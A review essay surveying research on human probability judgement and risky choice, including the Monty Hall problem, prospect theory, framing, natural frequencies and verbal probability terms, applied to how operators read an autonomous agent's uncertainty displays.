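*Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews 26 articles on the problem and reports that between 79% and 87% of people in different countries stayed with their first door. Believing that the two remaining doors have even chances doesn't explain this, since it would make people indifferent between staying and switching. One suggested explanation is that people expect to feel worse if they switch and lose than if they stay and lose. In one of the reviewed experiments, people switched more often when a computer had made the first choice.

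James, Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the Monty Hall Anomaly*, found no such effect. They had 77 students play 30 rounds each, with three coloured faces of a die in place of doors, and showed them the result of every round. The description of the choice made a large difference. In the original game, the experimenter ruled out a losing colour, and players switched 44.6% of the time. In some other versions, the experimenter instead told players that switching would win if either of the two colours they hadn't picked came up. The chances were the same, but players switched 91.7% of the time. This difference was already present in the first ten rounds.

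Practice helped much less. Some students played ten rounds of the original game, ten of another version, and then ten more of the original. They switched in 38.6% of the first ten rounds and 37.9% of the last ten. Saenen and colleagues found no study in which feedback led people to switch every time. Some players switched in about two-thirds of rounds, matching the probability that switching wins. This strategy wins 56% of the time, compared with 67% for always switching.

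### Possibilities people leave out

Johnson-Laird and colleagues proposed a general explanation for such errors in a 1999 paper on naive probability, which is how people who haven't studied probability reason about it. In their account, people build mental models, each representing a situation in which what they have heard is true. Unless they have a reason to think otherwise, they treat the models as equally likely and judge an event's probability by the share of models that contain it. To save effort, they usually leave out of each model what would be false in that situation.

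Johnson-Laird and Savary (1996), in *Illusory Inferences about Probabilities*, had already used the theory to predict some striking mistakes. They told participants that only one of these statements about a hand of cards was true:

- The hand contains a king, an ace or both.
- The hand contains a queen, an ace or both.

In one problem, people are told that only one of two statements about a hand of cards is true, and are asked whether the hand is more likely to contain a king or an ace. The king is more likely, because an ace would make both statements true and so cannot be in the hand. Most people choose the ace because it appears in both statements.

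The experimenters gave 24 Princeton students two such problems and two similar ones without the trap. The students got 71% of the ordinary problems right but only 17% of those with the trap, and 21 of them picked an impossible card at least once. Operators could face the same kind of problem if two scouts disagreed. One might report that the north bridge or the ford is open, or both, and the other that the south bridge or the ford is open, or both. If exactly one scout is right, the ford must be closed, even though it seems most likely to be open.

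Part of the effect may come from the wording. A reader could take the two statements as rules for dealing the cards, with only one rule in force. On that reading, the ace would be possible and more likely than the king. Real reports also rarely come with a guarantee that exactly one of them is true, so the illusion is better evidence about how people reason than about how often operators will be misled.

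Chen and colleagues summarize this research as showing that people give less weight to possible negative outcomes. In the card problems, though, people neglect false statements rather than bad outcomes. A display that says outright that the ford is closed would be more useful than one that gives failures more prominence, which wouldn't correct that mistake.

### Lists of ways to fail

How likely an event seems also depends on how detailed its description is. In a 1994 experiment by Tversky and Derek Koehler, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Other students judged the parts separately, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky (1997) separated two steps in this effect. Naming the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking, can make it seem more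 likely, and judging each part separately and adding up the answers can raise the total further.

If an agent replaces "this plan may fail" with a list of punctures, fog and a damaged bridge, operators may think failure more likely although the risk hasn't changed. But the effect isn't reliable. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found that listing typical examples had no effect and that listing unusual ones lowered the judged probability. In one such experiment, people thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from a disease. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski also failed to find that listing examples raised the judged probability. The examples seem to narrow what people think about, even when the description includes everything else. An agent that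 listed a few unusual ways for a plan to fail might therefore make the plan look safer than it is.

People tend to underestimate the probability of causes that are missing from a list. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Professional mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing. An agent that lists the ways its plan could fail should therefore also estimate the chance of failure from unlisted causes, and show the total chance of failure.

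### Overconfidence

People are often too sure of their estimates. Researchers have asked participants for a range that they were 98% sure contained some quantity, such as the value of a share index. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time instead of 2%. Experts and novices both made the mistake, and rewards for good calibration didn't remove it. Anchoring may be partly responsible, since people begin with their best guess and don't move the ends of the range far enough from it.

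People can be overconfident or too cautious when answering essentially the same question, depending on how it is asked. For 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named values that they thought had only a 10% chance of being too high, or only a 10% chance of being too low. The values were wrong in the specified direction 24% of the time, so this group was overconfident. A second group received the typical values from the first and judged the chance that each was wrong in that direction. They said 34% on average, but the correct figure was 26%, so this group was too cautious.

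This matters for the Army report's suggestion that designers replace probabilities with ranges. A range set by a human expert is likely to be too narrow. If the agent asks the operator for information, its calculations may also depend on whether it asks for a range or a probability.

### Strong and weak evidence

In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and others found that people react too weakly to new evidence, the opposite of what base-rate neglect suggests. In an example from Edwards's *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), one bag contains 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another contains 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. The task is to estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

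Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, leaving four red chips, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30:1, and the probability is 97%. People typically answered between 70% and 80%. Edwards called this conservatism and estimated that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

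People also judge the strength of evidence by the wrong feature of a sample, the proportion of each outcome. Tversky and Kahneman describe an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are one colour, red or white, and one-third are the other. Most people think that drawing 4 red balls out of 5 is stronger evidence of a mostly red urn than drawing 12 out of 20. The correct odds are 8:1 for the small sample and 16:1 for the large one, because they depend only on the surplus of red over white, which is 3 in the small sample and 4 in the large one. The odds people give are too low for both samples.

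In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2025), Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler suggest a way to reconcile the two kinds of error. People usually know which way to change their minds but not how far, they argue, so they make a moderate adjustment that is too large for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence. They found this pattern in abstract experiments, a more natural experiment, sports betting and financial markets. The worthless description of Dick fits the pattern as an extreme case of weak evidence, since it should have had no effect.

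An operator who reacts like this will change plans too readily after a vague complaint from a driver and not readily enough after a decisive report. In the coast road example, a driver's report should have reduced confidence in the agent's advice from 80% to 40%. An operator who lowered it only to 60% would still follow advice that was probably wrong. Warning operators to take drivers more seriously would help here but would make them overreact even more to vague complaints. It would be more useful to show operators how strong each report is, for example by stating how often drivers say the same thing when the agent is right.

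### The dispute over natural frequencies

Some psychologists attribute errors in judging probabilities more to the numbers people are given than to how people reason. The best-known test case is a medical problem in which 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Participants are asked how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer.

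With probabilities, the calculation of the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096), or 7.8%. The calculation is much simpler with natural frequencies, meaning counts of cases. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer.

When Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) gave people problems like this one, they reasoned correctly in 16% of answers when the problems used probabilities and 46% when they used natural frequencies. In a later study of doctors by the same researchers, the share rose from 10% to 46%. Natural frequencies help because these counts already include the base rate. Counts such as "80 of every 100 women with cancer and 96 of every 1,000 without" lose this advantage because the reader still has to bring in the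 base rate separately.

Dale Griffin and Roger Buehler (1999) objected that using frequencies doesn't generally remove bias from judgement. They asked students to predict whether they would finish real projects on time. Some judged the chance for a single project, while others estimated how many of a set of projects they would finish on time. Both groups were about equally overoptimistic. When the same people made both kinds of prediction, their estimated counts were less optimistic but still too high. Using frequencies didn't remove base-rate neglect or overconfidence about general knowledge either.

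These findings come from different tasks, although the Army report presents them as a conflict. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave people all the numbers they needed, and the difficulty was in combining them. Griffin and Buehler asked people to come up with the numbers themselves, and changing the format can't give people knowledge they lack or make them less hopeful about their own work. Natural frequencies should therefore help an operator combine an agent's figures with other known figures, but there is less reason to expect them to help an operator guess how a new agent will perform.

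Even for combining figures, natural frequencies have a limited benefit. A meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) pooled 226 results from 35 articles. On average, about 4% of people solved problems given in probabilities, compared with 24% for natural frequencies. Visual aids improved performance with both formats. So did joint figures, such as the number of women who both have cancer and test positive, which leave less to calculate. Researchers still disagree about why natural frequencies help. Some think the mind evolved to deal with counts, while others think counts simply make it obvious which group is part of which.

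Three-quarters of people still fail when the problem is given as counts. Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss (2018) looked at participants' written work to see why, and found that many had converted the counts back into probabilities and then couldn't complete the calculation correctly. Participants may have learned at school that such problems should be expressed as probabilities.

In calculating these percentages, researchers usually count an answer as correct only if it is exact or nearly so, which is more accuracy than an operator needs. An operator who says 15% instead of 7.8% will often still make the right decision, though one who says 80% won't. When the agent already has all the figures, it can also calculate the probability itself and display "8 in 103".

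### Can training help?

The Army report's fourth recommendation is specialized training for users. The best evidence for this comes from *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), by Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer. They wrote computer tutorials that taught some people to put numbers into Bayes' rule and others to turn probabilities into counts, using a grid or a tree diagram. Both groups could apply their training to new problems, but those taught to use counts improved more at first and kept the skill better. Some were still doing well about three months later, while those taught the formula had forgotten much of it.

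Calibration can also improve quickly, but the gains don't always carry over to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements, with detailed feedback after each session. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

The most realistic test comes from four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Some volunteers received less than an hour of training in practical habits, such as looking for base rates, and then spent months forecasting world events. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) report that the training made these volunteers' forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of untrained volunteers, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability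 and what happened.

Training may also reduce mental-model illusions. Chen and colleagues warn that people are hard to convince of the correct answers, but Yang and Johnson-Laird's *How to eliminate illusions in quantified reasoning* reported an effective way to counter illusions about statements such as "none of the plastic beads are red".

The recommendation is therefore sound, but a general course on probability would be a poor way to follow it. Because skills carry over unevenly, operators should practise with the display they will use, on decisions like the ones they will make, and repeat the training after some months. A better description may still help more than any course. James and colleagues' players switched doors without any training once they were told what switching would win.

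### Written problems and working operators

Researchers use short written problems because these isolate one step of reasoning and have a known right answer. The results can show that people tend to misread certain combinations of numbers when nobody helps them, but not how often those combinations come up at work. Most participants are also students who have no experience of the task and little to lose.

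A wrong judgement doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, found that irrelevant numbers strongly affected the probabilities that doctors gave but not the treatments they chose. With the two-plan display, an operator who takes A's 80% chance of success for 70% will still correctly pick Plan B. If A's chance were 90% and the operator took it for 80%, they would wrongly pick B.

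People can judge probabilities very well when they make the same kind of judgement every day and soon learn the result. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler (1977) found that American weather forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched the actual frequencies. The forecasters had a large advantage over most operators because they found out whether it rained, regardless of what they had forecast.

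Real work can also be harder than a written problem because an operator watching several vehicles has little working memory to spare. Saenen and colleagues discuss experiments in which people with less working memory to spare did worse on the Monty Hall problem. Operators also cannot rely on their memory of past results. In 60-round versions of the game, players remembered losing after a switch more often than they had, which gave them a reason to keep making the wrong choice of not switching. An operator could similarly overestimate how often overriding an agent went badly, unless the display keeps a count of the results.

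## Laboratory studies of choice when the probabilities are given

An operator can read a probability correctly and still choose the worse option. To study this, researchers tell participants every probability and payoff, so they have nothing to estimate, and record which gamble they choose. People's choices differ in systematic ways from those that would maximize expected value, and sometimes change when only the wording of the problem changes.

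### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) is the best-known account of these patterns. In one problem, people chose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The gamble is worth 3,200 on average, but 80% of people took the certain amount. When the same sums were losses, 92% chose the gamble, although it loses more on average.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the theory the form that researchers mostly use now. It changes both halves of the expected value calculation. People value gains and losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and the value of each is

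- for a gain of x: x^0.88
- for a loss of x: −2.25 × x^0.88

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra point matters slightly less than the one before. The 2.25 represents loss aversion, people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Typical participants wanted a possible gain of $202 to accept a coin toss that might lose them $100.

People also multiply each value by a decision weight instead of the probability itself. For a probability p, the weight is

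w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which give these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 95% | 0.793 | 0.850 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.945 |

The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students. The formula fitted their choices well between 5% and 95%, so the figures for 1% and 99% are extrapolations. Very close to the ends of the scale, people may greatly overweight a small chance or ignore it.

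The students valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at only $78. They treated a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a certain loss of $8, and a 95% chance as equivalent to losing $84. People take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid them when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. This is called the fourfold pattern, and 22 of the 25 students showed all of it. Chen and colleagues mention only that people take risks over losses and avoid them over gains. This leaves out the case most operators face, where failure is an unlikely loss and people tend to be too cautious.

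The weights also suggest that people may overvalue a rise from 95% to 99% when they choose, even if, as the Army report warns, it looks slight to them. In choices between gambles for a gain, that rise adds 12 percentage points of weight, while a rise from 50% to 54% adds 2. Going from 99% to 100% adds another 9 points, so a display that rounds 99% up to "100%" gives the plan an undeserved advantage.

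Professionals also favour certainty. Of 156 money managers at a workshop, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a stock market bet that could pay $75,000, $25,000 or nothing. Both options paid $25,000 if the market did not rise by much. When Tversky and Kahneman removed that shared payment, 77% chose the riskier option, although removing the same amount from both shouldn't affect which is better.

People also care about how precisely they know a probability. They would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with an unknown mixture. An operator might therefore reject a plan marked "75% to 85%" in favour of one marked "80%", even when the average result is the same. This is a possible drawback of the Army report's advice to show ranges. The effect can reverse in areas where people feel competent, so experienced operators may not react this way.

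### The two plans under prospect theory

Plan A had an 80% chance of gaining 100 points and a 20% chance of losing 200. Plan B had a 95% chance of gaining 60 and a 5% chance of losing 100. With the 1992 parameters, their values to a typical person are:

- Plan A: 0.607 × 57.5 − 0.257 × 238.3 = −26.3
- Plan B: 0.793 × 36.7 − 0.111 × 129.5 = 14.7

This person correctly picks B. But they would also turn down A if the only alternative were to do nothing, even though A gains 40 points on average.

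A has the higher expected value when its chance of success is above 84%, but the typical person would switch to it only at about 94%. At 90%, A is worth 70 points on average and B 52, so someone who kept choosing B would score about 1,800 fewer points over 100 missions. Loss aversion and the decision weights would each, on their own, move the switching point to about 90%. An operator could make this mistake even if the display were perfectly calibrated and they understood exactly what "90%" means.

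The underlying findings have held up well. In 2020, researchers put 17 of the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and got the same result on 94% of them, though 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The finding that attitudes to risk reverse when gains become losses replicated least well, holding in 73% of the tests across countries. These results are for groups, and a particular operator's parameters could be quite different.

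### How framing changes choices

The reference point depends partly on how the choice is described. Kahneman and Tversky told one group to imagine receiving 1,000 pounds and then choosing between another 500 for certain and a 50% chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84% took the certain 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. In this group, 69% gambled. Counting the initial sum, both groups were choosing between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. This effect appeared in all 19 countries in the 2020 replication.

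The most famous example is Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72% chose the certain option. When the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first and a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second, only 22% chose the certain option. Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem in 36 samples and found an effect about half the original size.

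Suppose a truck carrying cargo worth 100 points is stuck, and the agent offers to save part of the cargo for certain or to try to save all of it. The 1992 parameters predict these choices:

| Choice | Better by expected value | Choice if described as cargo saved | Choice if described as cargo lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 25 for certain, or a 20% chance of saving all 100 | Certain option | Certain option | Gamble |
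| Save 75 for certain, or an 85% chance of saving all 100 | Gamble | Certain option | Gamble |

In the first case, the person who reads about losses wrongly gambles because a certain loss of 75 points feels so bad. Describing the cargo saved prevents this error. In the second case, describing the cargo saved causes an error, because saving 75 points for certain is so attractive that the person gives up a better gamble.

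### Should the display show success or failure?

Chen and colleagues recommend showing mission success instead of the possibility of failure. The stuck truck example best supports this advice. Operators often have to decide whether to accept a setback or risk something worse, for example by sending a second vehicle after a lost one. Describing one option as a certain loss may lead them to gamble. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that people process information about losses less effectively.

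But labelling a chance "80% success" mainly affects which part of the risk the operator notices. This is different from describing the outcomes as gains, because the operator still knows they will lose 200 points if Plan A fails.

McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked people, including doctors, to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave a better chance of living for five years, but 10% of patients died during or soon after the operation, while nobody died during radiation treatment. When the figures were given as survival rates, 18% of people chose radiation, compared with 44% when they were given as death rates. The difference between 10% and 0% deaths evidently impressed people more than the difference between 90% and 100% survival, and the doctors were affected as much as anyone else.

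The success figures here made people more willing to accept an immediate risk, whereas Chen and colleagues expect them to encourage caution. Success figures could also make people more willing to accept plan A's extra risk, because that risk stands out less in success rates than in failure rates.

Failure figures have their own drawback. If A's chance of success is 90%, they would strengthen an existing tendency to be too cautious.

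Showing the figures for both success and failure is a better default, as in "succeeds 80 times in 100, gains 100; fails 20 times in 100, loses 200". Part of the framing effect may come from leaving half the information unstated. David Mandel (2014) found that most people took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and that the effect disappeared when the problem specified exact numbers. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) still found framing effects after removing the ambiguity, so complete descriptions may reduce the effect without eliminating it.

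Armstrong and colleagues (2002) gave people graphs of survival, deaths or both for a decision about preventive surgery. People who saw only deaths understood the information less well and were less willing to have the surgery. Those who saw both understood it about as well as those who saw only survival. This supports the Army report's concern about showing failure figures on their own, but gives no reason to leave those figures out. For a choice like the one about the truck, the display should show how much each option saves and how much it loses.

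### Described and experienced probabilities

Operators also learn about risks by watching missions, and people respond differently to probabilities learned this way. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Some students read the probabilities. Others pressed buttons to see sample outcomes from each option, as many times as they liked, and then made one choice that counted. Of the students who read the probabilities, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. Those who read about the rare loss acted as if it were more likely than it was, while those who sampled acted as if it were less likely.

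One reason is that people don't sample enough. The students typically drew about 15 outcomes, seven or eight from each option. Someone who draws seven times from the gamble has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. A meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues (2018), covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, confirmed that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. But a gap remained even when samples closely matched the true probabilities, so people also seem to weight experienced probabilities differently. The gap was larger when one option was safe and the other risky.

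Suppose the display gives a plan a 2% chance of failure, and the operator has watched 30 such missions without seeing one fail. This record suggests that the risk is close to zero, but it is weak evidence, because there is a 55% chance of seeing no failures in 30 missions if the true rate is 2%. Even over 100 missions, the chance is 13%. The operator may still conclude that the display overstates the risk and stop paying attention to it.

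When people have both a description of their options and experience with them, experience may well have more influence on their choices. Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez (2011) found that people who had both a description and repeated feedback made choices much like those of people who had only the feedback. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008) found that warnings had less effect on people who had already taken the risk safely than on people who got the warning at the start. Operators should therefore learn about rare failures before they experience a run of successes.

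A display could also explain why the two sources disagree, with a message such as "2 failures per 100 missions across the fleet; you have seen 0 in 30, which is common at this rate". The fleet's record gives the operator a larger sample than any one person can collect. Simulated failures in training would make rare events more vivid, but if trainers stage failures in half of the exercises, operators may come to expect far too many. Trainers should tell operators the true rate, or let them sample from a large set of simulated missions with failures at that rate.

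### Attitudes to risk or difficulty with the calculation?

Many economists treat loss aversion and decision weights as preferences. In this view, people who turn down a good gamble dislike the risk. A newer explanation is that people find gambles hard to evaluate and give rough answers. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) asked participants how sure they were that their own valuations of gambles were right. Those who were less sure adjusted their valuations less when the probabilities changed, so they overvalued unlikely gains and undervalued likely ones. Making the gambles more complicated had the same effect. People similarly overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence when they judge probabilities.

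*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested the explanation by removing the risk. Participants saw descriptions of 100 boxes of money, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at less than $22.50 is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

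People made the same kinds of errors in both versions. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to depart further from expected value with lotteries (correlation 0.62). If the fourfold pattern came purely from a dislike of risk, people would show it for lotteries but not for mirrors, and only 14% of participants did. The results were similar when Oprea used 4 boxes instead of 100 to make the arithmetic easier.

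Uri Simonsohn and three colleagues reanalysed the data and argued, on the blog Data Colada, that many participants had misunderstood the task. Three-quarters of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median person valued mirrors correctly at their average payout but valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21% of all participants valued a 10% chance of $25 more highly than a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

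Confusion alone could produce the pattern. Someone who picks answers at random from a scale of $0 to $25 will give $12.50 on average, which is too much for a 10% chance of $25 and too little for a 90% chance. Choices between two options avoid this problem, because random answers split evenly between them. George Wu, one of the four critics, ran an experiment of this kind and found that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries but not with mirrors.

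In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects that the critics' result depends on using the median. Among people who made no comprehension errors, average valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct figure in the direction prospect theory predicts, as did about 75% of all departures. Oprea adds that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the task, and that errors fell as people worked through them. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea also denies that complexity should replace prospect theory, which describes the pattern without settling its cause.

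Later work has weakened the evidence from mirrors but has not settled the wider question. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) reports a test in which 55% of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 such boxes. Those who passed the test valued mirrors much closer to their true worth. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of identifying mistaken choices: looking for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they are, and checking for the same pattern in a task where it is clearly wrong, as Oprea did. The three methods did not identify the same risky choices as mistakes.

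Oprea's strongest claim, that risk adds almost nothing to the fourfold pattern, looks doubtful because the people who understood the task best treated lotteries and mirrors differently. But difficulty probably explains part of the pattern, since Enke and Graeber's evidence doesn't depend on mirrors. Difficulty may explain more of the behaviour of a busy operator than of a student with no other task.

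If people have trouble because the calculation is difficult, a display should do more of it for them. It could show each plan's expected value, or mark the 84% at which A becomes better than B. Oprea's experiment with four boxes suggests that simplifying the numbers may not be enough. Showing the expected values may not be enough either, since the computer in the 1992 experiment displayed them for every gamble and the students still showed the fourfold pattern. However, the students were stating what the gambles were worth to them, so they had no reason to treat expected value as the right answer.

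If people choose as they do because they dislike losses, showing them the calculation again won't change their minds, and when the money is their own, their choices may not need correcting. An operator, however, is usually risking an organisation's vehicles. The organisation should decide how bad it is to lose one and include that in the payoffs. If a failed Plan A really loses 400 points instead of 200, an operator is right to refuse it at 90%. If it really loses 200, the organisation loses 18 points per mission when the operator refuses, and the remedy is an agreed rule for when to accept Plan A.

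## Experiments on display formats: numbers, words and pictures

A display can present an 80% chance of success as a number, as the word "likely", as a bar or as 16 filled dots out of 20. To find out which works best, researchers show people the same uncertainty in different formats and measure how accurately they read it, how well they decide, or both. The two measures can give different results, because people can choose well despite misreading a probability, and reading it correctly doesn't guarantee a good choice.

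### What people understand by "likely"

Most people have only a rough idea of what a probability word means. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which people gave the lowest and highest probability that each phrase could stand for. For the typical person, "almost certain" covered a range of about 10 percentage points and "possible" covered more than 50. People also choose different words for the same probability. When 20 people described 11 probabilities shown as slices of a wheel, they used 111 phrases.

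An organisation can give each word an official meaning, as the US National Weather Service did for rain. Its forecasters could write "likely" only for a 60% or 70% chance, and "chance" only for 30% to 50%. But the definitions didn't carry over to other subjects. When asked about medical risks, forecasters took "chance" to mean 39% for a common outcome (a twisted ankle being sprained, not broken) and 18% for a rare one (a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot). People interpret a word according to how common they already think the event is. An operator who interprets a word this way and then adjusts for the base rate will count the base rate twice.

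Listeners also tend to interpret a probability phrase as closer to 50% than the speaker meant. If an agent displays "very unlikely" for a 3% risk of losing a vehicle, its operator may think the risk is 10% or more.

People nevertheless like to use words when giving information. Ido Erev and Brent Cohen (1990) found that basketball experts preferred to give their forecasts in words, while most of the people who had to bet on those forecasts wanted numbers. In a later survey of 442 students, 65% preferred to give probabilities in words and 70% preferred to receive them as numbers. Hardly anyone preferred to give numbers and receive words. The students said that words were easier and more natural, and numbers more precise. Words are no easier than numbers for software to produce, so an agent has little reason to use words alone.

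Adding numbers to the words helps if people can see both at once. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested this online with 924 people, using phrases from a US intelligence standard that gives each one a probability range. People's readings matched the standard 32% of the time when they saw only the phrase, and 66% when the range followed in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Readings did not improve substantially when people had to hover over the phrase or click a link to see the range. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that printing ranges next to the phrases in climate reports had a similar benefit in samples from 24 countries.

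### Decisions based on words and numbers

Words are vaguer than numbers, but in most experiments they don't lead to much worse decisions. Budescu, Weinberg and Wallsten (1988) had people bid for lotteries whose chances were shown as numbers, as slices of a wheel, or as phrases they had earlier chosen themselves. With numbers, people won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less, but their bids and decision times were almost the same in all three formats. In Erev and Cohen's study, students ranked bets on real basketball games, knowing only the experts' forecasts. They did well above chance, and equally well whether the forecasts were in words or numbers.

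To explain this, Wallsten and Budescu suggest that people keep a vague idea of a word's meaning until they have to act, then settle on one value near the middle. The errors go in both directions, so the average result is hardly worse, but decisions vary more. An operator who takes "likely" to mean 80% on one mission and 90% on the next will switch from Plan B to Plan A even though nothing has changed. Words also did worse in an experiment with four possible outcomes instead of two, in which people had to estimate how often one of them would occur.

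The format also affects how much weight people give to the payoffs. Gonzalez-Vallejo, Erev and Wallsten (1994) gave people sets of gambles in which the bigger prizes were less likely. People tended to rank the gambles by probability when the probabilities were given as numbers, and by prize when they were given as words. The two groups did equally well on average only because each approach was right for half of the sets.

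In the two-plan example, operators who see probabilities as numbers would therefore lean towards B, which is more likely to succeed, while those who see them in words would lean towards A, which has the bigger payoff. Numbers help if A's chance of success is 80%, but at 90% they add to the caution that already makes people reject A too often. A display that gives exact probabilities should also give exact payoffs.

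No way of writing a probability seems to remove every bias. In *The Format in Which Uncertainty Information Is Presented Affects Decision Biases*, percentages weakened a well-known inconsistency in which people tend to prefer a certain 3,000 pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000, but switch to the larger prize when both chances are divided by four. Percentages strengthened, however, the inconsistency that the money managers showed when both of their options lost a shared payment.

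### Reading a probability and having to produce one

According to the Army report's first recommendation, numerical probabilities are confusing. Part of the evidence is *The Negative Effect of Probability Assessments on Decision Quality*, by Erev, Gary Bornstein and Wallsten (1993), which Chen and colleagues describe as showing that probability assessment led to worse basketball bets than verbal cues did. That description is probably misleading. In *The effect of explicit probabilities on decision weights and on the reflection effect*, Erev and Wallsten (1993) summarize the finding as showing that asking people to judge probabilities can bias their later decisions. This bias affects people who have to produce numbers, whereas an operator mostly reads them. Erev and Cohen did compare words with numbers in basketball bets, and the format made no difference to the payoffs.

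Erev and Wallsten asked people to choose among gambles that depended on events in a video game, whose chances they could judge by looking at the screen. One group simply chose, a second estimated the probabilities before choosing, and a third saw the true probabilities in place of the events. Both estimating the probabilities and seeing them made people pay less attention to the size of the payoffs, act more cautiously about gains and take more risks to avoid losses. But Erev and Wallsten report lower expected profits only for the group that made its own estimates.

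In experiments, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser gave national security professionals descriptions of possible operations, with the chances stated in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident. Designers should therefore be wary of making operators type in a probability before they choose, but this is no reason to hide the agent's own numerical estimate.

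### Blurred icons

An operator may have to track dozens of uncertain objects, and a percentage next to each one would clutter the screen. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) showed the uncertainty in the symbols instead. They took a radar icon for a friendly contact and another for a hostile one, then blurred and blended the two to make intermediate versions. A crisp icon meant that the contact's identity was nearly certain, and a blurred one meant that it could be either.

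Finger and Bisantz first found that people could sort and rank icons by how uncertain they looked. In their main experiment, people had to identify contacts on a simulated radar screen as friendly or hostile, using blurred icons, clear icons with a numerical probability, or blurred icons with the probability as well. Those with only blurred icons did better than the other groups on some measures and as well on the rest. In *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support*, a review for the Australian military, Chung and Wark (2016) report this as significantly better decision-making, a stronger claim than Finger and Bisantz made.

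Chung and Wark suggest that the added number may have overloaded people. The number may also have been of little use, because someone who only has to call a contact friendly or hostile mainly needs to see which it resembles more. Plan A requires a finer judgement. The blurred series had 13 icons, so if they were evenly spaced, each step was about 8 percentage points. An operator could not tell from such an icon whether A's chance was 80% or 86%, which call for different decisions.

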